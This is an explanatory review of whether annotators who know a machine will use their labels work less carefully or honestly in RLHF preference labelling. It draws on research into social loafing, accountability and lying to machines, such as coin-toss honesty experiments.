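# Does knowing a machine consumes your work degrade the human feedback used in training?

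## How human feedback trains a model, and how a machine can be its audience

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact, tone or helpfulness. Many of the judgments come from annotators, people a company or its contractor pays to label, rate, compare or write material for training or testing a model. Annotators usually know that software will collect their choices and that a model will learn from them. That knowledge might lead them to work less hard, less accurately or less honestly than they would for a human reader, and the finished model might be worse as a result. The evidence on both points comes from psychology, economics and computer science, and much of it concerns tasks other than labelling.

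### From one comparison to a trained model

A language model is first trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue a passage but will not reliably answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the standard method for training it further in three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. Next they collect preference data, which are records of which answer a person preferred out of two or more, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set the pattern for ChatGPT, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples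 in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) explains that annotators can also give a yes-or-no verdict or a written comment, but developers mostly train on comparisons. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes the stored record as a prompt and a pair of responses, with one marked as preferred. Lambert notes that some early projects offered annotators eight grades, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, then reduced the grades to A or B before training. After that step, a hesitant choice, an emphatic one and a careless click are all recorded the same way. Both answers may also be wrong, since the label records only which one the annotator preferred.

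To turn these records into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 of 100 annotators would choose A. Adding ten to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference counts. Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. Picking B also produces a correction to the score difference about 2.7 times as strong (0.73 against 0.27), so a surprising label changes the scores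 more than an expected one. The formula has no term for the annotator's reason, so a choice of B has the same effect whether the annotator spotted an error in A or stopped reading.

The reward model then scores many answers that no person has seen, so a habit among annotators can spread beyond the pairs they compared. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how strongly training can optimize for the scores. Some developers instead use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative that trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. This makes little difference to the question here. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical analysis of what annotators' judgments are for, extends almost all of its argument to DPO, since the human choices still supply the signal.

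### Where human labels still enter

When RLHF began, people were the only workable source of both example answers and judgments about them. Automation has since replaced them unevenly. Lambert reports that models now write most of the example answers for the first training step, and write them better than most people could at that scale. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model by checking its result automatically. Preferences can come from AI feedback, in which a language model compares the two answers, sometimes against a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. According to Lambert, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, occasionally above ten dollars, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

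In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on either human preference data, priced at $1.30 an example, or conversations that other models had written and labelled for one to two cents each. At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did as well or better. On general helpfulness, human data caught up only at $13,000, where it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarisation it never caught up. A language model judged the outputs, but in a check on 50 comparisons per task it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. The result is a strong argument for small teams to start with AI labels, but weaker evidence about the largest developers, whose models are far bigger and for whom $13,000 is a trivial sum.

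Those developers still use people. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training material in its public summary of Gemini's training data, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists it too. According to Lambert, leading laboratories regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They buy it from specialist vendors. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw away a good part of the early batches. People also write prompts and supply the test questions and answer keys that everyone uses to measure the models. The exact mix is a trade secret. In its *Google Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI companies on openness, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as not disclosed.

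Some researchers have found it best to send most comparisons to a model and the difficult ones to people. Where developers do this, people judge the items on which AI labels are least trustworthy, so an annotator's lapse in care is hard to catch with cheaper checks.

### Receiver, judge and learner

A person's perceived audience is whoever or whatever they believe will receive, judge or use their work. A machine can be this audience in several ways. It may simply receive the work, as when someone reports their income to a web form instead of a clerk. It may judge the work and perhaps decide the pay. Or it may learn from the work, so that its later behaviour depends on what the person did.

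These roles give people different reasons to change their behaviour. Someone who lies on a form doesn't have to face another person. A worker graded by software may start to produce whatever the software seems to reward. Someone teaching a model may try to teach it something in particular. Early results also differ by role, and describing them as a single "effect of a machine audience" would obscure the difference. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found that online workers with an AI evaluator produced more output, but its quality was lower after controlling for quantity. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, people accepted or refused proposed splits of money, and those who knew their choices would train an AI changed them to instil the behaviour they wanted.

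Preference labelling can involve all three roles at once. When an annotator compares two answers on a vendor's website, the site records the choice. Some of the items are gold questions, whose correct answers the vendor already knows, and a program marks the annotator's responses to them. Months later, a reward model learns from the whole batch. A human reviewer at the vendor may also read a sample of the work, and researchers at the client company, who helped write the instructions, will notice if the data fail to improve their model. How far a laboratory finding about one role applies to this annotator depends on which of these audiences the annotator has in mind.

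The behaviour that might change can also be divided into effort, care and honesty. Effort is how much work a person puts in, including the time they spend and whether they read both answers to the end. Care is how accurately they do the work. Honesty is whether they report what they believe or did. Effort and care can move in opposite directions, as in the experiment by Almog and colleagues, where workers' output rose while its quality fell. Honesty can also vary independently of both. An annotator who pastes the two answers into a chatbot and submits its verdict as a personal judgment has been dishonest and has hardly worked, but the label may still be accurate. Another might read every word, and so pass any test of attention, but then mark the answer they think a model *ought* to give instead of the one they prefer.

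Both the number and the pattern of labelling errors affect the reward model. Careless annotators can introduce noise, which is random error that averages out over many labels, or bias, which is error in one direction and does not average out. In the earlier example, 73 per cent of attentive annotators choose A. If some of them start clicking at random, A's share falls towards 50 per cent, but A stays ahead, and the reward model can still learn the correct order from enough labels. If they instead pick the longer answer, and B is longer, collecting more of their labels reinforces the error.

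Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI labels are low in noise and high in bias. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the claim about human data. It examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that movement may reflect real disagreement, because leaving people out also changes whose opinions count, but errors that simply cancel out are unlikely to produce shifts this large.

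Using human labels as the standard for everything else can also hide a bias that annotators share. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), for instance, defines bias in AI labels as any departure from the probabilities with which humans choose. This definition is sensible for its purpose, but if knowing that a machine consumes their work shifted all annotators' choices in the same way, the shift would become part of the standard, and an AI judge without it would be considered biased.

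### The experiment that would answer the question

The cleanest test would give every annotator the same preference task, with identical pairs, pay, instructions and checks. Researchers would randomly assign each annotator to be told either that a person will use the labels or that a model will learn from them. They can keep both statements true by using each set of labels as described. Random assignment spreads diligent people, experienced people and people who dislike AI across both groups, so a difference in accuracy too large to be chance must come from what the annotators were told.

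Matters of taste have no right answer, so to measure accuracy, many of the pairs would need a planted flaw, such as a factual error in one response. Showing some pairs twice, with the responses in the opposite order, would help distinguish random clicking from a habit of choosing the left-hand response. To learn whether any drop in label quality affects the model, the researchers would then train one reward model on each group's labels and test both on the same new comparisons.

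Much of the method for testing this already exists. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) randomly assigned annotators to three conditions until each had ten people, and had every condition label the same pairs, 50 per person. It varied the annotators' training and the wording of the question. A study of audience would need two changes. The 2025 study replaced people who failed to pay attention, which was reasonable for its purpose, but inattention is one of the outcomes at issue, and discarding it could erase the effect. The groups would also have to be larger. Ten people with 50 pairs each provide 500 labels, enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 75 per cent to about 67 per cent four times out of five. Detecting a fall to 72 per cent would take around 3,400 labels per group, and more in practice, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other.

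Searches of the research literature and the web up to December 2026 found no experiment that randomised who or what preference annotators believed would use their labels. Researchers have randomised other features of annotation. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) assigned 2,784 people to conditions that differed in task design, incentives and the quality of an AI's suggestions. For *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), experimenters secretly swapped the choices of 50 preference annotators, who mostly failed to notice. The closest study, by Almog and colleagues, varies whether the evaluator is a human or an AI, but it concerns a machine that judges, and the task was not preference labelling. The gap is consistent with the complaint in *Science of Data Collection* (2024) that AI research has made surprisingly little use of social science to understand annotators' motives. Lambert still lists how annotators'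 working context affects their preferences and the resulting model among the field's open questions.

The large stock of existing preference data cannot fill the gap, because nearly everyone who supplied it for pay knew its purpose. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), for example, all 20 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, saw the sentence "Your judgment will help improve AI systems" in their task description. If such a group labels three quarters of the pairs correctly, its data cannot show how many it would have labeled correctly for a human reader. High agreement among annotators would not settle this either, because people who all take the same shortcut can agree very well.

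A few sources of preference data involve people who may not be thinking about training a model. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Banerjee and colleagues used among others, comes from existing Reddit posts, where people were responding to one another. ChatGPT sometimes asks users to pick between two responses. Lodoen and Orchard, who reproduce one such screen, can only presume that the choice will train a future reward model, and many users may never consider it. Comparing either group with paid annotators would not isolate the effect of audience, because the groups also differ in pay, in the questions, in the answers on offer and in the kind of person who takes part.

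## What research on audiences and accountability predicts

No experiment has varied the audience for preference labels, so the best guide is older research on how people behave when others watch them, check their work or form an opinion of them. Psychologists and economists built several theories from that research. The theories make different predictions about an annotator who believes that only a machine will use the work, because they attribute an audience's influence to different things: its presence, its ability to link bad work to a name, its demand for reasons, or its opinion of the worker. Software, for example, can link work to a name better than most supervisors can, but few people would expect it to think less of them.

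### Working in front of others

Social facilitation is the change in a person's performance when other people are present. Early researchers found both improvements and declines, and in 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed an explanation. He argued that the presence of others raises a person's arousal, which strengthens the dominant response, the one the person is most inclined to give. Seitchik (2016) explains that an audience therefore helps on simple or well-practised tasks, where the dominant response is likely to be right, and hurts on complex or unfamiliar ones, where it is likely to be wrong.

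Bond and Titus (1983), in *Social facilitation*, pooled 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants and found that the presence of others made people faster at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones. It also made simple work slightly more accurate, though that gain might disappear if unpublished null results were included. All the effects were small. In a typical experiment, the presence of others explained between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the variation in performance, which for two equal groups means a gap of about 0.11 to 0.35 standard deviations. If accuracy among annotators had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of this size would move the average by about 1 to 3.5 points.

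Choosing between two long answers to a technical question is a complex task, so Zajonc's theory predicts that annotators would do it slightly better without a human audience. Easy comparisons would take them a little longer. But an annotator at home is alone whether a person or a model eventually gets the labels, so the theory applies only if a distant reader counts as being present. One early experiment suggests that attention matters more than physical presence. Fifteen students did a word-recognition task alone, 15 did it in front of two spectators, and 15 did it near two people who were not watching. Only the spectators strengthened dominant responses. The groups were small, but if the result is right, a distant reader might have some effect on annotators who believe that someone is looking.

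### Losing one's work in a pile

Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. In a 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies, Karau and Williams put the average difference at about 0.44 standard deviations, above the range for social facilitation. They argued that people work hard when they expect their effort to improve their own performance, their performance to improve the group's result, and that result to bring them something they value. Working in a group can weaken each of these expectations. Karau and Williams found less loafing when someone could evaluate each person's contribution and when the task was meaningful. Later field experiments on online labelling directly varied how meaningful the task was.

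People's effort can depend on whether they think their output is identifiable. Williams, Harkins and Latané (1981) asked people to make as much noise as they could, alone or in groups. People made less noise when they thought others were shouting with them. They stopped loafing, even in groups, once they believed the experimenters could pick out each person's contribution. In a follow-up, people who thought nobody could ever identify their output made little effort even when they shouted alone.

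Preference data combine both situations. The model learns from everyone's labels pooled together. Someone who labels 50 of the 33,000 prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model has covered 0.15 per cent of them, and nothing in the finished model's behaviour will reveal who they were. But the vendor's database usually stores an annotator's identity beside every choice. The research therefore predicts that annotators will loaf if they think about the model but not if they think about the database. It also predicts that replacing a human user with a machine will make no difference if both can trace the labels equally well, and that a client who receives an anonymous file will get less effort than a program that keeps a score for each person.

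The figure of 0.44 compares working in a group with working alone. Annotators' labels are always pooled, so the figure doesn't estimate how much a machine audience would degrade their work. Many of the experiments also used unpaid students and short tasks, such as shouting in a laboratory. Annotators who need work next week have a reason to keep up their effort that those students lacked.

### Having to give reasons

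Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments and found that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under narrow conditions. People must expect to answer for a judgment before they form it, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience must also seem well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask, and more concerned with how people reached a judgment than with which one they reached. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock included respect for the audience among the conditions.

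An earlier experiment shows why the audience's views matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a nuclear freeze. They told one group that its answers were anonymous and would go to researchers at another institution. The others expected to defend their opinions in a taped discussion with another participant. Some knew nothing about this person's views, some expected a liberal and some expected a conservative. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half afterwards.

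Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, with 1 for a single-minded argument and 3 for one that recognised competing considerations. Among people who wrote first, the anonymous group averaged 1.56 and those facing a stranger of unknown views averaged 2.05, a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations when calculated from the published test statistic. People who knew the stranger's politics showed much less of this increase and instead shifted their stated opinions towards the stranger's. On a 7-point scale of liberalism, the anonymous group averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal 5.49 and those expecting a conservative 4.37.

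When people stated a position before writing down their thoughts, accountability made those thoughts *less* complex, because they used the writing to defend what they had already said. Those facing the stranger scored 1.39, against 1.64 for the anonymous group. A vendor that makes annotators explain each choice after clicking on it may therefore collect defenses of those choices. All these scores measure the structure of an argument, not whether its conclusion is correct.

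Like many annotators, the anonymous participants gave their judgments to strangers who would never ask about them. People read the participants' answers, but the participants did not have to justify them, so telling such a group that software would read the answers instead would not reduce accountability. The theory predicts that people will take less care only when the machine replaces someone who would have asked them questions.

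When software grades work with gold questions, it creates outcome accountability, meaning that people answer for whether their results are right. Under process accountability, they answer for how they reached them. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and judge probabilities better. But in one experiment it describes, outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that called for a holistic judgment, though it worsened performance on simple analytical tasks. Deciding which of two replies is more tactful seems closer to a holistic judgment, while checking a calculation in one of them is analytical. Gold questions might therefore improve judgments of tact but make people worse at checking calculations.

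Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory comparison was fair. Participants who had to explain their process usually didn't know which procedures the evaluator favoured, so they had to think broadly, while participants who answered for outcomes often knew the standard. The process groups also typically expected an interview, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views, whereas some outcome groups only received a bonus for correct answers. An annotator who hears from the platform only through an accuracy score is in much the same position as those outcome groups, because the annotator knows the standard but has no conversation with the evaluator.

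People who know the standard they will be judged by tend to conform to it. Annotators have written guidelines, and they learn how the client applies them from their scores on gold questions. Tetlock's experiment suggests that they will start to choose the answers they expect to find in the key. This is useful if the developer wants everyone to apply the same rules, but if it wants to learn what people prefer, the feedback will reflect the developer's own opinions instead. Since all the annotators adjust towards the same key, the error would be a shared bias rather than random noise.

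People judged by scores can also game them. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, recall that managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising each year, manipulated the timing of shipments so that earnings grew steadily. They suggest that intelligence analysts could raise their accuracy scores by making more easy predictions. Annotators could similarly pick easy batches, or learn to recognise gold questions and save their attention for them. Holding people accountable for outcomes may also affect their honesty. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which participants made simulated investment decisions on behalf of someone else. Participants who expected to explain the outcome took more risks that would profit themselves at the other person's expense, while those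 who expected to explain their process took fewer.

Even a well-designed demand for reasons doesn't always improve judgment. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability reduces bias only when the bias comes from neglecting relevant information or from not paying attention to how one decides. An annotator who doesn't know enough chemistry to spot an error will miss it no matter who the audience is. Tetlock and Mellers also cite evidence that accountability makes people more easily distracted by uninformative details, which in a preference task might include headings or a confident tone. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, neither process nor outcome accountability improved people's moral judgments.

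### Lying, and looking like a liar

Economists have studied honesty by asking people to roll a die in private and paying them according to the number they report. The researcher cannot tell whether any one person lied, but can compare a group's average with what fair dice would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this type, covering 429 versions of the task and more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a six-sided die paid its number in dollars, that would mean an average report of about $4.13, compared with $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone claimed a six. Raising the stakes 500-fold made little difference.

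After testing many explanations against further experiments, Abeler and colleagues concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be *seen* as honest. A simplified version of this account treats a lie as worthwhile when

g > c + s × p,

where g is the money gained, c is the person's own discomfort at lying, s is how much they would mind if others thought them a liar, and p is how much the lie raises the audience's estimate that they lied. Suppose a lie would bring in 50 cents, the discomfort is worth 30 cents, s is 40 cents and p is 0.6. The costs add up to 54 cents, so this person tells the truth. If the audience is a machine whose opinion they don't care about, s falls to zero, the cost drops to 30 cents and they lie. Someone whose discomfort is worth 60 cents is honest with either audience, so the size of the effect depends on how many people are near the margin. A coin-toss experiment,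 described in the next section, tests this by changing who receives the report.

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) found evidence that concern for image affects how much people lie. Their participants drew a number and could earn more by reporting a higher one. Some who lied reported less than the maximum, apparently to make the report plausible. They did this more often when the experimenter could not see the number they had drawn. When the experimenter could see it, a small lie was as easy to detect as a large one, so lying less did not make them look more honest. Lying less would also do nothing for their image if a machine received the report and no person ever looked at it. In that case, the theory predicts that people who lie will report the maximum, as long as they don't fear punishment.

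The comparison with annotation is imperfect because annotators earn the same whether they choose A or B, so they have no financial reason to misreport their preference. They can, however, gain money by lying about how long they spent, whether they checked the facts, or whether they wrote an explanation themselves. If people are more reluctant to lie to a person than to software, annotators should pad more timesheets and hide more chatbot use when only software receives the claim, with little direct effect on the labels of people who did the work. This prediction assumes that lies are equally likely to be detected in both cases, which is rarely true on annotation platforms. A program that compares claimed hours with mouse activity may deter lies that a trusting supervisor would miss.

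### Treating a machine like a person

All these arguments assume that people respond differently to machines than to other people. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that mostly they don't. In their view, known as "computers are social actors", social habits are so ingrained that a few cues, such as language or turn-taking, trigger them even though people know that a computer has no feelings. In one experiment by Nass and colleagues, people who had worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably, apparently out of politeness, when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on another computer or on paper.

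On this account, annotators should give a machine that converses almost as much effort and honesty as they give a person. The evidence for this weakened in 2023, when Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. She suggested that the effect may hold only for new technology. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and far more fluent, so her result leaves open whether people are polite to them. But an annotation platform is often a form with two text boxes and a button, which has very few of the cues Reeves and Nass had in mind.

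Related research shows that weak cues of being watched can be unreliable. In 2006 Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put pictures above an honesty box for drinks in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the picture showed a pair of eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers. Later studies of generosity had mixed results, and two meta-analyses by Stephanie Northover and colleagues in 2017 found no overall increase. In 2019, however, Keith Dear and colleagues pooled experiments on antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, and found that images of eyes reduced it by about a third.

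This may be a problem for experiments that vary the audience with a line of text. A sentence saying that a person will read the labels may be a weaker cue than a pair of eyes, and annotators in a hurry may not read it. A null result could then mean either that the audience doesn't matter or that annotators didn't notice the sentence. Tetlock and colleagues used a much stronger cue, with a taped conversation and a signature on the answers. They also asked participants afterwards whether they had expected to talk to someone. The accountable participants rated their nervousness at 4.30 out of 7, against 3.11 for the rest. An annotation experiment could also ask people at the end who they thought would use their work.

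### Where the predictions part

Annotators can be more accountable when their work is meant for a machine than when it is meant for people. Suppose a client buys 50,000 labels for its staff to read, but receives them without names and never opens the file. A platform, meanwhile, tells its annotators that only a model will use their labels, but its software times each comparison, grades their answers to gold questions (those with known answers) and suspends anyone who scores below 80 per cent. Social loafing theory predicts that the platform's annotators will work harder than the client's. Research on accountability suggests that they will also conform more, because they are learning which answers the platform accepts. But if people stay truthful because they want to look honest, the client's annotators may make fewer false claims, provided they believe that someone will read their work.

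A study that compared only these two arrangements could not show whether the audience or the checking caused any difference. To separate the two, researchers would have to test human and machine users, each with and without item-by-item scoring. Social loafing theory predicts that raters will put in more effort when each item is scored, whether the user is a human or a machine. Theories of image concern predict that raters' honesty will still differ between human and machine users when the chance of detection is the same.

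| Theory | Prediction when annotators believe only a machine will use their labels | Observation that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Social facilitation | Slightly better accuracy on hard comparisons, slower work on easy ones | Whether a person watching live lowers accuracy on hard pairs and speeds up easy ones |
| Social loafing | Less effort if labels enter an anonymous pool, no loss if software traces each one | Whether effort changes with traceability but not with the kind of user |
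| Accountability | Less careful thought if the machine replaces someone who asked for reasons, conformity to the answer key if it grades | Whether grading helps annotators catch flaws that the guidelines mention but not flaws they omit |
| Lying costs and social image | More false claims about work done, little direct change in labels | Whether false claims rise when only software receives them and the chance of detection stays the same |
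| Computers as social actors | Little difference, especially if the machine converses | Whether a conversational interface narrows the gap between human and machine audiences |

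## Experiments on honesty when a machine receives the report

If people are honest partly to look honest, they should lie more when nobody is there to judge them. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, tested this on 468 students in Zurich. Each student tossed a coin ten times in private, usually at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each winning toss they reported. The researchers promised not to ask about the results.

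The researchers had some students read out their results to an experimenter over Skype with the camera off, some type them to an experimenter in a Skype chat, and others fill in a web form. A year later the researchers repeated the call and the form with new students and added an automated phone line, which played recordings of the experimenters' voices. The experimenters knew every student's name and email address, so no group was more anonymous than another.

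As in the die-roll studies, only a group's average can reveal lying, and honest reports would average about 50 per cent. To estimate how much lying took place, suppose that students report all their wins truthfully and turn a share m of their losses into wins. Their reported success is then p = 0.5 + 0.5m, which gives

m = (p − 0.5) / 0.5.

This is (0.617 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 23.4 per cent, for the web form and (0.538 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 7.6 per cent, for the call.

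| How students reported | Students | Reported success | Losses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a person | 152 | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 86 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Automated phone line | 69 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Web form | 161 | 61.7% | 23.4% |

Students therefore lied about three times as often on the form as on the phone. The 23.4 per cent rate is the share of losing tosses that were faked, so it is consistent with just under a quarter of the students faking every loss, or with every student faking just under a quarter of their losses. The difference in money was modest, with an average of about 12.3 francs per student on the form and 10.8 on the phone.

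The automated line is the most informative comparison because it differed from the call only in having no person on the other end. Students lied on the line nearly as much as on the form, and more than on the call (p ≈ 0.025). When a person was on the other end, they lied about as much when typing as when speaking.

The size of the lies suggests that students lied less to a person because they wanted to look honest. Ten fair tosses produce eight or more wins only 5.5 per cent of the time, so anyone who claims that many looks suspicious. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4 per cent made such a claim, against 20.9 per cent of those who reported to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which are plausible, were about equally common in both groups, and more common than luck would explain. Students therefore exaggerated a little to both people and machines, but told implausible lies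 mainly to machines.

Maréchal and colleagues also tested other explanations. Cautious students did not react most strongly to the experimenter, as they should have if students had feared punishment. Students also felt equally little time pressure with people and machines. The researchers then asked 156 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine taking part. These workers expected to care much less about the experimenter's opinion when using the automated line, and guessed that students had claimed 7.3 wins out of ten on the line and 5.9 on the call. The real figures were about 6.0 and 5.4, so the workers were right that students claimed more wins on the line but thought them less honest than they were.

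In a second experiment, 380 new students first reported ten coin tosses on a form. They then tossed the coin ten more times and chose whether to report those results by phone or on a form. About half chose each. Students were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had claimed in the first round. The preference for the form was probably stronger among students who had lied, because some of the high scorers were honest but lucky and had no reason to avoid a phone call.

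This choice matters for annotation because annotators also choose where to work. If dishonest people prefer jobs without human contact, a platform run entirely by software will attract more of them, even if the software doesn't make anyone less honest. Comparing that platform with one that has human supervisors would mix the effect of who joins with any effect the software has on their honesty.

### What the students had in common with annotators

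An experimenter welcomed every student, received the results and arranged the payment. The experiment therefore varied whether a person was present when students reported their results, not who eventually used the report. Students who filled in the form could expect researchers to read it, yet they lied three times as often as students on the phone.

Annotators already submit most of their work through forms, so the machine condition may be normal for them. If they behave like the students, telling them that a person will read their labels next month, or that a model will learn from them, won't change how honest they are. Any loss of honesty would have come earlier, when they started reporting through a web page instead of to a supervisor. A vendor that wanted more honest timesheets would do better to collect them in a short call than to promise that someone will read them.

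Even this baseline is uncertain, because other researchers have found people more honest on forms. In *Would I lie to you?*, Biener and Waeber (2024) had people report a private random draw, with money at stake, to either a chatbot or a human. They also varied how much agency the other party showed, meaning signs that it could act and respond for itself. People were least honest with a chatbot that showed no agency and most honest with a human who did. Signs of agency made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots. People were as honest on a standard online form as in a chat with a human, whereas the Zurich students lied on the form about as much as they did to a recording. People may imagine a researcher behind some forms and not others, but neither experiment tested this. If Biener and Waeber's result applies to annotation, moving a timesheet from a form to a chatbot would make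 it less reliable.

Earlier work is mixed too. Maréchal and colleagues cite two experiments, from 2014 and 2015, in which honesty did not differ significantly between telephone and computer. In another experiment they cite, a robot monitor reduced cheating about as much as a human monitor did. A machine can apparently discourage cheating in some circumstances, perhaps when it seems to be watching people, which a web form rarely does.

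### When a lie can be caught

The Zurich students could lie without risk, but an annotator who lies may lose pay or access to the platform. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* (2025) describes an experiment that added such a risk. 170 students in Germany each drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One winner in each session received €15 times the number they had reported, unless a check uncovered a lie. The researchers had secretly made 95 of the 100 cards twos. Nobody drew a higher number, so the researchers knew exactly who had lied.

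Higher claims were more likely to be checked, and bigger lies were more likely to be penalised. A winner who had drawn a two and claimed a six faced a 60 per cent chance of a check and then a two-in-three chance of a penalty, which made the overall chance of a penalty 40 per cent. The penalty cut the prize from €90 to €15. On average the lie still paid €60 (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 15), twice the €30 for telling the truth. An experimenter ran the check for some students by drawing numbered balls, and a computer program ran it for others. Some students knew the rules and the odds, while others knew only that a human or a machine would decide.

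Among students who knew the rules, 48 per cent lied to the human auditor and 49 per cent to the machine, and they lied by similar amounts. Students who could work out their chances seem to have cared little whether a human or a machine checked them. Among students who did not know the rules, 40 per cent lied to the human and 58 per cent to the machine, but with only about 40 students in each group, that gap could be due to chance. There was a clearer difference in how much the liars exaggerated. Those who faced a machine with hidden rules exaggerated by 0.7 more on average than those who faced a human with hidden rules, and 18 of the 22 claimed a six.

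That last comparison includes only 39 people, all of whom lied. If the kind of auditor also affects who decides to lie, the two groups may have differed from the start. The result is still relevant because annotation platforms have good reason to hide which items are gold questions and how their fraud checks work. Checks by a machine with secret rules might not create many more cheats, but they might lead the people who do cheat to do so on every item. For example, an annotator who would have used a chatbot for only the hardest comparisons might use it for the whole batch.

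People seem to feel less judged by AI agents even when they only imagine dealing with one. In *No one is watching* (2026), Espartel, Rohden and Araújo asked 128 people what they would do if an online shop mistakenly gave them an extra £200 off a computer. On a 7-point scale, intention to keep the money averaged 5.41 among people who imagined being served by an AI agent and 4.74 among those who imagined a human employee. The AI group also worried less about making a bad impression, and people who worried less were more willing to keep the money.

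Espartel and colleagues then tried two remedies. They told some of another 241 people that the shop audited its discounts and would find the error, but this did not significantly narrow the gap between the AI agent and the human. They asked some of a further 196 people to write about a time when they had worried about someone's judgment of them, but this did not make people feel more judged by the AI agent. A reminder on an annotation page that "quality matters to our team" might fail for the same reason. However, participants were responding to imaginary situations, and the differences in intention were barely statistically significant. The results are better evidence for the explanation based on social image than for how paid workers would behave.

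### Reporting work that never happened

In most of these experiments, participants could raise their pay by lying, whereas an annotator is more often tempted to submit a choice without doing the reading. Dickinson and McEvoy (2020), in *Further from the Truth*, measured both lying for money and skipping the work. They asked 654 people to flip a coin ten times and report the number of heads. The participants were students in a laboratory, students from the same pool working online, and anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk. About half the people in each setting received flat pay, and the rest received 25 cents for each head they reported.

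When heads earned money, students who had passed an attention check reported an average of 5.7 heads in the laboratory and 5.3 online, and Mechanical Turk workers who had passed it reported 6.5. By the same conversion as before, the three groups reported roughly 14, 6 and 30 per cent of their tails as heads. If anything, students lied less for money online than in the laboratory.

With flat pay, people skipped the task more often online than in the laboratory. Dickinson and McEvoy counted anyone who spent under 45 seconds on the page as a "fake flipper", because only about 1 per cent of laboratory students with flat pay were that fast. Online, 16 per cent of students and 50 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers with flat pay were fake flippers. The shares were lower when heads earned money, at 7 and 26 per cent, though the bonus instructions also took longer to read.

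The flat-pay result is probably the closest of these findings to preference labelling, because workers earned the same whatever they reported. Flat-pay workers on Mechanical Turk reported 5.2 heads on average, almost exactly what honest flipping would produce, and only the time they took showed that half of them had probably never flipped a coin. A batch of preference labels could likewise contain a believable mixture of As and Bs from people who read neither answer.

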